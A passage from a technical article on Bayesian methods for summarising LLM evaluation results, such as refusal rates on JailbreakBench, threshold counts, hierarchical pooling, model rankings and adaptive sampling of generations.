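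A single run can't estimate the lowest rate, because each input gets only one label and the lowest label is either 0 or 1. One failure on any input makes it 0. If a system refuses each of 100 requests 97% of the time, a single run has a 95% chance of containing at least one failure, which would give a lowest rate of 0 instead of 0.97. A single run can also overestimate the lowest rate. If the system always refuses 99 of the requests and refuses the last one half the time, half of all single runs will contain no failures and give a lowest rate of 1 instead of 0.5.

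On ALFWorld, the deterministic run completed 11 of the 15 tasks, so its lowest label was also 0. That doesn't show how often, if ever, the agent would complete the four failed tasks when it samples its output.

The lowest rate describes only one input, so a system with one bad request can get the same result as a system with 30. Adding inputs to a benchmark can lower this rate but never raise it, so results from benchmarks of different sizes aren't comparable. The estimate also tends to be too low when there are few generations per input.

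A single flawed input can also determine the lowest rate. If a supposedly harmful request is actually harmless, a very low refusal rate for it may be the right behaviour. The simulation can help find such inputs by recording which input has the lowest rate in each draw. The evaluator should read the inputs recorded most often before publishing the lowest rate.

### Graded labels

Some judges give grades instead of yes-or-no labels. A refusal judge, for example, might grade each response as full refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, extends the benchmark mean to this case.

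Each input now has several rates, one for each category, and they add up to 1. The prior for these rates is the Dirichlet distribution from the previous section, and the update is still just addition. The uniform version starts with one imaginary observation in each of K categories and adds the real counts. Let $c_{mk}$ be the number of generations for input m that fall in category k, and let $w_k$ be the score that the evaluator gives that category. The estimated rate for the category is

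$$p_{mk} = \frac{c_{mk}+1}{n+K}$$

The expected benchmark score S and its variance are then

$$E[S] = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{k} w_k\,p_{mk}$$

$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = \frac{1}{M^2(n+K+1)}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left[\sum_k w_k^2\,p_{mk} - \Big(\sum_k w_k\,p_{mk}\Big)^2\right]$$

With two categories that score 0 and 1, these become the formulas for the benchmark mean under a uniform prior.

Suppose one request gets 40 full refusals (scored 1), 6 partial compliances (scored 0.5) and 4 full compliances (scored 0). The Dirichlet parameters are 41, 7 and 5, which add up to 53. The expected score is (41 + 3.5)/53 = 0.84, with a standard deviation of 0.043.

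The choice of scores can change the conclusion. Hariri and colleagues compared 20 models on mathematics problems under 12 grading schemes, which combined correctness with features such as answer format, length and the model's confidence. The same model came first under every scheme they selected for comparison, but the order in the middle of the ranking depended on the scheme. For example, gpt-oss-20b at its high reasoning setting overtook OpenThinker2-32B under schemes that gave more weight to appropriate confidence.

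An evaluator who doesn't want to choose scores can choose a cutoff instead, as in the earlier example of ratings of at least 4. This turns the graded problem back into the yes-or-no one. If the categories are in order and $a_k$ is the Dirichlet parameter of category k after the update, then the rate of grades at or above the cutoff ℓ is

$$\phi_\ell = \sum_{k \ge \ell}\theta_k \sim \text{Beta}\Big(\sum_{k\ge \ell} a_k,\ \sum_{k<\ell} a_k\Big)$$

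In the example, the rate of full refusals follows Beta(41, 12). The rate of anything short of full compliance follows Beta(48, 5), because 41 + 7 = 48. The same addition works for any group of categories, so they don't have to be in order.

The Dirichlet model ignores the order of the ratings until the evaluator picks a cutoff, so a rating of 5 is no more evidence for future 4s than for future 1s. Kher and colleagues also tried an ordinal probit model, which assumes that each rating comes from a hidden quality score plus random noise. Under this model, a 5 makes a future 4 more likely, which should help when there are few ratings.

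The comparison of the models used 100 answers that two language model judges rated from 1 to 5. The goal was to estimate how many answers a judge would give a 5 more than 75% of the time. The ratings were drawn from each judge's own probabilities for the five scores, so the true number was known. One judge, Gemma-4-31B, often split its ratings between the two ends of the scale, which a single hidden score with ordinary noise can't produce. When the sampling concentrated on uncertain answers, the probit model's 90% credible intervals for this judge contained the true number in only 13% to 23% of runs, while the Dirichlet model's contained it in 98% to 100%. The Dirichlet model is probably the safer default unless the evaluator has checked that the ratings cluster around one value.

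### Ranking models by their average

Hariri and colleagues use the benchmark mean mainly to rank models. They tested 20 open models on four sets of 30 competition problems (AIME'24, AIME'25, HMMT'25 and BrUMO'25), with 80 trials (sampled answers) per problem, or 2,400 per model on each set.

They checked how quickly smaller samples reproduced the ranking from all 80 trials. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. With ten trials per problem, τ was above 0.9 on all four sets, so at most about one pair of models in 20 was in the wrong order.

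Getting every position right took much longer. For a group of 11 models, the ranking by average stopped changing after a mean of 44.2 trials on HMMT'25 and 27.1 on BrUMO'25. The best pass@k score needed 69.5 and 48.5 trials, respectively. On AIME'25, the ranking by average didn't always settle within 80 trials. With all 20 models, the ranking never settled in at least one resampled dataset for each of the four sets.

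The comparison with pass@k is a little unfair, because the reference ranking is based on average success. A model that solves more problems at least occasionally can rightly rank higher on pass@k even if its average is lower. The speed also isn't an advantage of Bayesian statistics. Under a uniform prior with n trials per problem, the expected benchmark mean is (na + 1)/(n + 2), where a is the plain average accuracy. This mean always rises with a, so the Bayesian calculation ranks models exactly as the plain average does, and what it adds is an estimate of the uncertainty.

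To judge whether one model is really better than another, Hariri and colleagues divide the difference between the two expected means by its standard deviation:

$$z = \frac{|\mu - \mu'|}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2}}$$

Here μ and μ′ are the expected benchmark means of the two models, and σ and σ′ are their standard deviations. A z of 1.645 means a 95% probability that the order is right, if the distributions are roughly normal.

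A simulation with 30 problems compared two imaginary models with true averages of 60.8% and 62.1%. After 80 trials per problem, the better model ranked higher 83.7% of the time. The z-score reached 1.645 after about 199 trials and 1.96 after 285. Differences of about one percentage point are common on leaderboards, but few evaluators run close to 199 trials.

Hariri and colleagues ranked 20 models and gave neighbouring models the same rank when z for the pair was below 1.645. This produced only 11 distinct ranks on AIME'25, where five models shared fifth place, 13 on AIME'24, and 14 on each of the other two sets. Because the rule compares only neighbours, a chain of close pairs can give the same rank to two models that clearly differ.

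Hariri and colleagues also recommend the simpler rule of declaring no winner when the two credible intervals overlap. This keeps people from reading too much into small gaps, but it is much stricter than the z rule. Two equally wide 95% intervals stop overlapping only when z reaches about 2.77, where the order has a 99.7% chance of being right. To meet this rule, the two imaginary models would need roughly 565 trials per problem instead of 199. Overlapping intervals therefore don't show that two models are equally good, and a developer who has to choose between two similarly priced models should still pick the one with the higher average.

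The choice of ranking method matters less than the number of trials. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared 72 methods, including voting rules and the rating systems used in chess, on 20 models and the same four problem sets. With all 80 trials per problem, the other methods' average agreement with the ranking by benchmark mean was between 0.93 and 0.95, depending on the set, and 19 to 34 of them gave exactly the same order. With one trial per problem, even the best method reached only 0.78 to 0.86, depending on the set. At 0.86, about 13 of the 190 pairs of models are in the wrong order.

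They also tried to get more out of a single trial by adding the deterministic answer to each problem to the prior, as if it were an earlier observation. This reduced the variation between single-trial rankings by 16% to 52% and gave the best agreement on three of the four sets, but it didn't help on HMMT'25, the hardest set. When they combined all four sets, it lowered the agreement from 0.865 to 0.786. Deterministic decoding can favour different models than sampling does, and a prior based on it biases the ranking towards those models.

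### Matching the summary to the question

| Question | Summary |
|---|---|
| How often will the behaviour occur if people send every input equally often? | Benchmark mean |
| How many of these tasks can people rely on the system to do? | Threshold count |
| How well does the system hold up against someone who knows its weakest point? | Lowest rate |
| Which of two systems does better on average? | Difference between benchmark means |
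| How good are the outputs when partial success counts? | Average graded score |

The plain average gives every input equal weight, but inputs rarely receive equal traffic. If the evaluator knows what share $s_m$ of requests each input will receive, the expected rate is $\sum_m s_m\mu_m$, and its variance is the sum of each input's posterior variance times $s_m^2$. Suppose a system refuses 99 requests 99% of the time and one request 2% of the time. The plain average is 98%, but if the request it rarely refuses spreads online and makes up half the traffic, the system will refuse only about 50% of what it receives.

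## How separate priors distort the summary, and what pooling changes

So far, every input has had its own prior, usually uniform or Jeffreys, and the results on one input have had no effect on the estimate for another. With 50 generations and a few failures, the choice between these two priors makes little difference to the estimate for a single input. But a summary of the whole benchmark combines the effects of all the priors, which add up because they usually pull the estimates in the same direction.

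### What a hundred vague priors imply

Suppose a benchmark has 100 inputs, and the rate for each has an independent uniform prior from 0 to 1. The prior on their average is much narrower, because high and low rates largely balance out. It has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of √(1/12 ÷ 100), or 0.029. An evaluator who uses these priors to express ignorance about each input is therefore 95% sure, before seeing any data, that the benchmark mean lies between 0.44 and 0.56.

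The table shows what separate priors on 100 inputs imply for each summary before the first generation.

| Summary | Uniform priors | Jeffreys priors |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark mean, 95% interval | 0.44 to 0.56 | 0.43 to 0.57 |
| Expected threshold count at 0.95 | 5 | 14 |
| Lowest rate, median | 0.007 | 0.0001 |

Few evaluators would accept these beliefs if they saw them stated explicitly. For example, a developer who has trained a model to refuse harmful requests expects a high average refusal rate, so they don't think an average above 0.6 is almost impossible.

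### Three cases where the summary goes wrong

Suppose all 100 inputs have a true refusal rate of 0.9, and the evaluator runs each one ten times. About 900 of the 1,000 generations will be refusals. The uniform priors add 100 imaginary refusals and 100 non-refusals, so the expected benchmark mean is (900 + 100)/(1,000 + 200), or 0.833. The 95% credible interval runs from about 0.81 to 0.85, well below the true rate. With Jeffreys priors it runs from about 0.84 to 0.88, which is still too low.

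Adding more inputs of the same kind makes this worse, because the interval shrinks while the error stays the same. More generations per input reduce the error, but slowly. With 50 per input, a typical interval under uniform priors is 0.876 to 0.893, and a typical interval reaches 0.9 only at about 185 per input. The error nearly disappears when the true average is close to 0.5, where both priors are centred, so it barely affects the GAIA average of 54%.

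The same error appears in real data. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, ran attacks from Garak, an open-source security test suite, 25 times each on two small open models. On a test of whether the models invent JavaScript packages, about 4% of the attempts succeeded. Separate uniform priors gave an estimate of 7% for both models, as expected from (0.04 × 25 + 1)/(25 + 2) = 0.074, and neither credible interval included 4%.

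Suppose the system refuses each of the 100 inputs ten times out of ten. Each input's probability of passing the 0.95 threshold is 0.69 under the Jeffreys prior and 0.43 under the uniform prior, so the expected threshold counts are about 69 and 43. The 95% intervals, 60 to 78 and 33 to 53, don't overlap, although both priors are supposed to be vague.

Both counts are also hard to believe. A count of 43 would mean that 57 inputs have refusal rates of 0.95 or less, and the chance of seeing no failures in their 570 generations would then be at most 0.95^570, or about 1 in 5 trillion. Even with only six such inputs, the chance of no failures would be at most 0.95^60, or 4.6%. So without any prior, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that at least 95 of the 100 inputs exceed the threshold.

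The posterior is so far off because separate uniform priors gave only about a 1 in 10 million chance that 20 or more inputs would clear the threshold. The ten refusals on each input then raised the odds for that input alone, although the other 990 refusals are good evidence that this system refuses this kind of request.

Separate priors pull down the estimate of the lowest rate across inputs. Suppose the system refuses each of 100 inputs 50 times out of 50. The median of the lowest rate is about 0.93 under Jeffreys priors, with a 95% interval of 0.875 to 0.957, and 0.91 under uniform priors. With 1,000 inputs and the same perfect record, the median under Jeffreys priors would fall to 0.89. Some decrease is reasonable, because a longer list has more chances to include a bad input. But the system never failed in those 50,000 generations, so the low estimate comes from the prior rather than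 from any observed failure.

This effect can't explain the very low refusal rate that Kher and colleagues found for at least one request on JailbreakBench. If the system refused a request in every trial, its refusal rate for that request is almost certainly at least 2%, whichever prior the evaluator uses. The system must therefore have complied with some request nearly every time.

### How far the case studies depend on the prior

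Kher and colleagues tested this sensitivity in an appendix by rerunning each case study with five symmetric priors, from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(0.1, 0.1). For each prior, they compared the expected threshold count with the simple count from all the stored generations. The table shows the difference between the largest and smallest average error across the five priors when every input gets the same number of generations.

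| Benchmark | Number of inputs | Difference at 2 generations per input | Difference at 5 generations per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 27 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| ALFWorld | 15 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| MT-Bench | 80 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 65.3 | 60.4 |

On JailbreakBench, the choice of prior changes the average error in the threshold count by about 60 inputs out of 100. When an input gives five refusals in five samples, the probability that its refusal rate is above 0.95 is 0.26 under Beta(1, 1) and 0.89 under Beta(0.1, 0.1). About 95 of the inputs do have refusal rates above 0.95 and will usually give five refusals, so they add roughly 25 to the estimated count under Beta(1, 1) and roughly 85 under Beta(0.1, 0.1).

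The appendix was mainly meant to check whether choosing inputs adaptively makes the estimates depend more on the prior, and Kher and colleagues conclude that it doesn't do so systematically. They also write that the posterior "remains usable at very small budgets". That seems fair for MT-Bench, but not for JailbreakBench, where the prior almost entirely determines the count at five generations per input. The prior has an especially strong effect on refusal benchmarks, because most of the rates are near 1 and the threshold is high.

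### Letting the inputs share a prior

Kher and colleagues list treating inputs as independent as one of the main limitations of their method, and suggest hierarchical modelling as future work. In a hierarchical model, all the rates come from one shared distribution, whose shape the evaluator estimates from the data. If 99 inputs nearly always produce refusals, the estimated refusal rate for the hundredth also starts high, and comes down if its own results show fewer refusals.

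The simplest version keeps the beta prior but fits α and β to the counts from all the inputs. For any α and β, the beta-binomial distribution gives the probability of the count on each input. Multiplying these together gives the marginal likelihood:

$$L(\alpha,\beta) = \prod_{m=1}^{M}\binom{n_m}{r_m}\frac{B(\alpha+r_m,\;\beta+n_m-r_m)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

The evaluator finds the α and β that make the observed counts across all inputs most probable, then updates the resulting prior separately with each input's counts. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes. Because there are only two unknowns, a spreadsheet solver can usually find them.

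Each estimate then moves from the input's observed fraction towards the shared mean, μ₀ = α/(α + β). The posterior mean is the same weighted average as before, but now the data determine both μ₀ and the weight of the prior, κ = α + β. If the observed fractions differ by no more than chance would produce, the fitted κ is large and all the estimates move close to the shared mean. If the inputs do differ, κ is small and each estimate stays near its input's observed fraction.

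One serious weakness of empirical Bayes is that it treats the fitted α and β as if they were known exactly. When the system refuses every input every time, the marginal likelihood keeps rising as β approaches zero, so the fitted prior is a spike at 1 and the method gives a probability of 1 that all the inputs clear the threshold. In the first case above, where every true rate was 0.9, roughly half of all possible datasets would give an infinite κ and a zero-width interval for the benchmark mean.

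A full hierarchical model avoids this by putting a prior on α and β as well. A computer draws plausible values of α and β, draws every input's rate given those values, calculates the summary and repeats. The rates are no longer independent, because they all depend on the same uncertain α and β. The Poisson binomial distribution therefore holds only for a given draw of α and β, and the evaluator has to average over the draws.

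The next table compares the three cases. The hierarchical model has a flat prior on the shared mean μ₀. In the first row, the data also determine κ. The results in the last two rows hold approximately for any fixed κ.

| Data on 100 inputs | Summary | Separate uniform priors | Separate Jeffreys priors | Hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 9 refusals in 10 on average, true rates all 0.9 | Benchmark mean, 95% interval | 0.81 to 0.85 | 0.84 to 0.88 | 0.88 to 0.92 |
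| 10 of 10 on every input | Expected threshold count at 0.95 | 43 | 69 | Above 99 |
| 50 of 50 on every input | Lowest rate, median | 0.91 | 0.93 | Above 0.99 |

The hierarchical results are much more sensible here, but they rely on exchangeability, the assumption that the evaluator has no reason, before seeing the data, to expect the behaviour to be more common on one input than on another. A benchmark that mixes ordinary harmful requests with a few carefully designed attacks doesn't meet this condition.

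### When pooling hides a bad input

Suppose an evaluator runs 100 harmful requests ten times each. The system refuses 90 requests all ten times, nine requests nine times, and one request five times. The best-fitting shared prior is roughly Beta(10.1, 0.15), with a mean of about 0.985.

| Refusals in ten | Number of inputs | Mean, separate uniform priors | Mean, shared prior | Pass probability at 0.95, separate uniform priors | Pass probability at 0.95, shared prior |
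|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |

The shared prior raises the expected threshold count from about 40 to about 92, which is probably much closer to the truth. But it also raises the estimate for the worst request from 0.50 to 0.75. If the model really fails on that request half the time and users send it 1,000 times, there will be about 500 failures, but the evaluator will expect only about 250.

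The evaluator would at least notice that request, since its pass probability is still close to zero. A request with a true refusal rate of 0.8 is more dangerous, because it has an 11% chance of being refused ten times out of ten. Its pass probability would then be 0.96 under the shared prior. Under a uniform prior it would be 0.43, and the evaluator would know to keep testing. The shared prior is right on average over requests like those it was fitted to, but an attacker doesn't pick requests at random from that population.

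Pooling does protect against the opposite mistake. If 100 inputs all have a refusal rate of 0.9, there is a 72% chance that at least one produces six or fewer refusals in ten samples. An evaluator who relied on that result alone would report a weak spot that doesn't exist.

Running the suspicious input more times can show which mistake is being made. After 25 refusals in 50, the shared prior in this example gives an estimate of 0.58, and after 100 in 200 it gives 0.52. A safety evaluator could reasonably use the pooled model for totals and averages, but publish the raw counts for the worst inputs and run those inputs again before trusting their pooled estimates.

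Pooling can change a conclusion. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) tested whether stopping evaluations early had changed their scores. Analysed separately, six of nine comparisons showed no meaningful change and three were undecided. When a hierarchical model pooled them, all nine showed no meaningful change.

Pooling is fair for two of the undecided comparisons, which were noisy but centred close to zero. The third had a known reason to differ, which counts against treating it as exchangeable with the others. The stopping rule had tracked the most common score, while the comparison used the average score. The margin for a "meaningful" change had also doubled for that comparison, from 0.1 to 0.2 points on its ten-point scale, which would have changed its verdict even without pooling.

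### Evidence from language model evaluations

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, designed *HiBayES*, a framework and software package for fitting hierarchical models to evaluation data. It is meant for data with several levels, such as repeated runs of questions within subject areas, across several models. It is especially meant for agent evaluations, where datasets are small and a single task can cost hundreds of dollars.

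One of the institute's demonstrations used GAIA results from four language models at different levels of reasoning effort. Success rates were mostly high or low, and some tasks were always or never solved. The institute compared three statistical models using WAIC, which estimates how well a model would predict new data and penalises unnecessary flexibility. A beta-binomial model that included reasoning effort fitted better than both a binomial model that included it and a baseline model.

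A binomial model assumes that reasoning effort and its other factors fully determine a task's success rate. The beta-binomial model lets the rate vary between tasks even when those factors are the same. Its better fit is evidence that tasks differ in ways the factors don't capture, as the rest of this method assumes. The comparison didn't include separate priors for each task, so it doesn't show how much pooling improves on them.

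Pooling can also make almost no difference. Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, used empirical Bayes on 57 olympiad problems with 24 short attempts per problem. For each of four models, they fitted a beta prior shared across the problems by maximising the marginal likelihood, then predicted how many of 171 longer attempts would succeed. The average prediction error was 5.92 attempts with the shared prior and 5.94 without it. The predictions without it used raw counts rather than separate uniform priors, so they didn't have the bias described above. Pooling had little to correct because there were 24 attempts per problem and the target was a total.

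### Beta-binomial or logit-normal

The shared distribution doesn't have to be a beta distribution. The main alternative, the logit-normal model, converts each rate into log-odds, which can take any value, and assumes that these follow a normal distribution:

$$\ln\frac{\theta_m}{1-\theta_m} = \mu + \sigma z_m, \qquad z_m \sim \text{Normal}(0,1)$$

Here μ is the average log-odds and σ measures how much the inputs differ. Pilditch, of the UK AI Security Institute, compared this model with a hierarchical beta-binomial model in a simulation. The simulated rates came from beta distributions, which should favour the beta-binomial model. Pilditch simulated 20, 50 or 100 inputs with ten runs each, at nine average rates from 0 to 1, and repeated each combination 25 times.

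| True average rate | Average error, both models | Coverage of 94% intervals, logit-normal | Coverage of 94% intervals, beta-binomial | Sampler failures, beta-binomial relative to logit-normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.022 | 80% | 81% | 120 times as many |
| 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.012 | 78% | 78% | 192 times as many |
| 0 and 1 | 0.005 to 0.007 | 0% | 0% | 9,206 times as many |

The two models were about equally accurate, but the beta-binomial model was much harder to compute. Both used Markov chain Monte Carlo, which explores the posterior by a guided random walk. The last column counts divergences, warnings that the walk has failed to follow the shape of the distribution. At average rates of exactly 0 or 1, the beta-binomial model produced 73,646 divergences and the logit-normal model produced 8. In the worst case, thousands of draws from the beta-binomial model contained only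 as much information as 7 independent draws.

This is a good reason to prefer the logit-normal model in software that has to run unattended, but a weaker objection to the beta-binomial model itself. The marginal likelihood already averages over the individual rates, so an evaluator can calculate it on a grid of α and β values instead of using a random walk.

The intervals contained the truth about 80% of the time, though they are meant to contain it 94% of the time. Pilditch attributes the shortfall to the limited data and to the indirect way the model estimates the population average. The second reason can account for nearly all of it. The intervals are for the average rate of the inputs in the benchmark, but the simulation checked them against the average of the whole population from which the inputs came. With these settings, the choice of inputs and the randomness of the runs add equal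 variance, and the intervals include only the variance from the runs. They should then contain the population average about 82% of the time, close to what Pilditch found.

The zero coverage at true rates of exactly 0 and 1 is also less serious than it sounds, because the average error is under one percentage point. The intervals always miss these rates because neither model can put an interval's end at exactly 0 or 1. Still, an error of half a percentage point matters for a request that people send a million times. Pilditch's software also limits every rate to between 0.0025 and 0.9975 to keep the calculation stable, so it can't be used to check a threshold of 0.999.

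### Pooling only similar inputs

Evaluators can pool parts of a benchmark separately. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) treats broad domains such as coding and law as independent, because they rely on different skills, and pools only the subdomains within each one. A safety evaluator could likewise pool only within each category of harm. In Larsen's study, results for copyright and self-harm requests differed so much that those for one are of little use in estimating the other.

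Llewellyn and colleagues group prompts by the meaning of their text. A separate language model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm then clusters the prompts with the closest lists, and every prompt in a cluster shares a single success rate with a uniform prior. The number of clusters is unknown, so the method averages over many possible values and gives more weight to those that fit the results.

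They tested it on four Garak attacks and the same two models. Clustering reduced the error in predicting held-out results by 4% to 73% compared with simpler models. Treating all the prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6, because near-duplicates of a prompt add little new information.

Clustering also changes what the final score means, because Llewellyn and colleagues give each cluster equal weight, so ten versions of one attack count as much as a single version of another. On the attack where this mattered most, the plain success rates were 31% for one model and 21% for the other. Clustering narrowed the gap to about 25% and 24%, and hand-labelled clusters reversed the order, to 20% and 23%. The clustered score suits questions about types of attack, but the plain average is still the right measure for questions about the specific prompts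 on the list.

For safety work, the weak point is the assumption that all prompts in a cluster share one rate. Requests with nearly the same meaning can get very different responses. On DeflectBench, GPT-5.5's refusals depended heavily on the template around the request, but a clustering method might well group prompts by the claim they discuss instead. The cluster's average would then hide a prompt that the model never refuses. Llewellyn and colleagues suggest letting rates vary within clusters as a future extension.

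### Bounding the count without a prior

Separate priors and shared priors can give very different threshold counts from the same data. Ye's frequentist interval for the share of inputs at or above a threshold needs no prior, so it avoids the choice.

The basic idea can be seen with two cut-offs. Suppose the evaluator runs each input 50 times, and the threshold is 0.95. An input below the threshold has at most a 7.7% chance of 50 refusals in 50. An input at or above it has at least a 96.2% chance of 45 or more. Let $\mu_k$ be the expected share of inputs with at least k refusals, and let $P_k$ be the chance that an input with a rate of exactly 0.95 gets at least k. The true share at or above the threshold must then satisfy

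$$\frac{\mu_{50}-P_{50}}{1-P_{50}} \;\le\; \text{share} \;\le\; \frac{\mu_{45}}{P_{45}}$$

If 90% of the inputs have perfect records and 93% have at least 45 refusals, the share is between 89.2% and 96.7%. This range does not account for chance in the observed percentages.

The full method uses about 30 cut-offs at once and allows for chance in the observed shares. If $T_k$ is the observed share of inputs with at least k successes, and $P_k(\theta)$ is the chance that an input with rate θ reaches k, then the method keeps a distribution of rates, H, only if

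$$\left|T_k - \int P_k\,dH\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\Lambda V_k(H)}{M}} + \frac{\Lambda}{3M}, \qquad V_k(H) = \int P_k(1-P_k)\,dH$$

for every cut-off. Here Λ is ln(2K/0.05) for K cut-offs and 95% confidence. Standard optimisation software then finds the two ends of the interval.

$V_k(H)$ leaves out the differences between inputs, which makes the intervals much narrower. When Ye used the usual variance for randomly chosen inputs instead, the intervals were typically 1.6 times as wide with 32 runs per input and 3.8 times as wide with 512.

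The 95% guarantee holds for any number of inputs and runs, if the runs are independent. It also holds for all thresholds at once, including one the evaluator picks after seeing the results. A developer could still choose a flattering threshold, but the interval for it would be valid.

The bootstrap has no such guarantee, and its coverage fell short in 41 of the 135 simulated settings. In tests based on real results from eight sets of mathematics answers, its worst coverage was 0% with 32 runs per problem, 2% with 128 and 70% with 512. The bootstrap fails because it repeats any bias in the observed fractions. In the earlier example of 100 inputs with a refusal rate of 0.94, the true threshold count is zero, but the simple count was about 42 and the bootstrap interval would be roughly 32 to 52.

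Ye's guarantee comes with wide intervals. The smoothed share of problems that a model can ever solve gives full credit for any success rate of at least 1% and partial credit below that. For a pool of 1,022 combinations of problem and model, the interval for this share was 28 percentage points wide with 32 runs each, 14 with 128 and 6 with 512. With 30 problems, the intervals were 32 to 39 points wide, and every simulated benchmark of 100 problems or fewer gave an interval at least 10 points wide. Another method, AMARI, usually gave narrower intervals on the real data with 128 runs or fewer, but its guarantee is only approximate and covers one summary at a time.

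For benchmarks as small as GAIA and ALFWorld, which have 27 and 15 inputs in the case studies, Ye's intervals would probably be too wide to be very useful. An evaluator with a small benchmark could instead report the threshold count under both separate and shared priors, and treat a large difference between them as a sign that there isn't enough data to determine the count.

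## Choosing which input to sample next and when to stop

The calculations so far used the same number of generations for every input, which is simple but uses some generations on inputs whose results are already clear. In the earlier four-input benchmark, the system refused 50, 50, 49 and 40 times out of 50. Under the Jeffreys prior, the probability that the fourth input's refusal rate exceeds the 0.95 threshold is 0.00007, so running that input again will almost certainly not change the threshold count. If the evaluator splits another 40 generations equally, ten go to that input.

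Kher and colleagues instead choose the next input after every generation, using the results so far. Their method does not determine when to stop, so a separate rule is needed for that.

### What one more generation is worth

The variance of the threshold count is the sum of q(1 − q) over all inputs, where q is an input's pass probability. Kher and colleagues define the reward of a generation as the expected fall in this variance. Each input has a separate prior, so a new generation changes the pass probability of only one input. The terms for the other inputs cancel when the reward is calculated.

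Let $q^+$ be the chosen input's pass probability after a label of 1, and $q^-$ its pass probability after a label of 0. If the input's behaviour rate is θ, the reward is

$$R(\theta) = q(1-q) - \left[\theta\,q^+(1-q^+) + (1-\theta)\,q^-(1-q^-)\right]$$

The evaluator doesn't know θ, so greedy allocation uses the posterior mean instead. (Greedy allocation is unrelated to greedy decoding.) The table shows the calculation for choosing between the first and third inputs, again with the Jeffreys prior and a threshold of 0.95.

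| | First input, 50 of 50 | Third input, 49 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass probability now | 0.977 | 0.836 |
| Pass probability after another refusal | 0.978 | 0.843 |
| Pass probability after a non-refusal | 0.843 | 0.603 |
| Posterior mean | 0.990 | 0.971 |
| Variance now | 0.023 | 0.137 |
| Variance after another refusal | 0.021 | 0.133 |
| Variance after a non-refusal | 0.133 | 0.239 |
| Reward | 0.0002 | 0.0016 |

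Greedy allocation picks the third input, whose reward is about nine times as high. A non-refusal would increase the variance for either input, but that outcome is unlikely, and the variance falls on average.

With the posterior mean in place of θ, the reward simplifies to

$$R = \frac{\left[\nu(1-\nu)\,p(\nu)\right]^2}{ab}$$

where a and b are the posterior's parameters and p(ν) is its height at the threshold. A generation is therefore worth most on an input that has few generations so far and whose rate could easily be close to the threshold. An input with no generations has a reward of 0.019 here, more than ten times that of the third input.

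The best input to sample next also depends on which summary the evaluator needs. For the benchmark mean, the same reasoning gives a reward proportional to μ(1 − μ)/(a + b + 1)², where μ is the posterior mean. By that measure, the fourth input is the best one to run next, although its reward for the threshold count is almost zero. An evaluator who needs several summaries shouldn't allocate the whole budget by the threshold count.

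### Greedy allocation and Thompson sampling

Greedy allocation repeats a short loop:

1. Calculate the reward for every input at its posterior mean.
2. Send the input with the highest reward to the system, and have the judge label the output.
3. Add 1 to that input's α if the label is 1, or to its β if the label is 0.
4. Go back to the first step until the budget runs out.

Thompson sampling changes only the first step. It draws a random rate from each input's posterior and calculates the reward at that rate instead of at the posterior mean. Suppose the draws are 0.997, 0.985, 0.962 and 0.812, as in the earlier simulation of this benchmark. The rewards are then 0.0009, −0.0004, 0.0007 and almost 0, so the next generation goes to the first input, not the third. A reward can be negative here because a surprising label would increase the variance, and the drawn rate may make such a label more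 likely than the posterior mean does.

The random draws make Thompson sampling try a wider range of inputs, which helps in many problems where early results can mislead. In the experiments, however, greedy allocation was slightly more efficient, and Kher and colleagues suggest the extra exploration may not be needed here.

Greedy allocation can still stop sampling an input too early. Suppose an input's first generation is a non-refusal. Under the Jeffreys prior, its pass probability drops to 0.005 and its reward to 0.00006. Any input with only refusals will then take priority over it until that other input reaches 60 refusals. But an input with a refusal rate of 0.96, which clears the threshold, has a 4% chance of starting with a non-refusal. With an average of 50 generations per input, greedy allocation might never return to it. An evaluator could guard against this by sampling every input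 five or ten times before switching to greedy allocation.

### How many generations this saves

Kher and colleagues compared the two methods with equal sampling, which cycles through the inputs in order. They ran each method 1,000 times per benchmark, drawing from stored outputs that the judge had already labelled instead of generating new ones each time. They stored 100 outputs per input for MT-Bench and JailbreakBench and 20 per input for the agent tasks. Greedy allocation and Thompson sampling chose two of the JailbreakBench requests so often that the researchers had to add 200 outputs for each of those requests.

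Accuracy was measured by the average error in the expected threshold count. On GAIA, greedy allocation reduced this error to 0.5 inputs with about 8 generations per input, while equal sampling needed about 14. Greedy allocation used 43% to 44% fewer generations than equal sampling on the two agent benchmarks and over 50% fewer on MT-Bench, but no fewer on JailbreakBench.

An appendix repeats the comparison at other thresholds. The target is equal sampling's error near the end of the budget, at 15 generations per input for the agent tasks and 50 for the other two benchmarks. Savings are measured by how much sooner greedy allocation reaches that error and stays there.

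| Threshold ν | GAIA | ALFWorld | MT-Bench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% | 30% | 84% |
| 0.6 | 53% | 53% | never reached | 72% |
| 0.7 | 47% | 27% | 52% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 20% | 60% | 54% |
| 0.9 | 40% | 47% | never reached | never reached |
| 0.95 | 67% | 40% | 74% | 0% |

The savings are usually large, but they vary irregularly with the threshold. In three of the combinations, greedy allocation never matched the final accuracy of equal sampling. It does better with small budgets. At ten generations per input, its error was lower than that of equal sampling in 22 of the 25 combinations tested (one of the 25 is not in the table).

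### Why JailbreakBench is different

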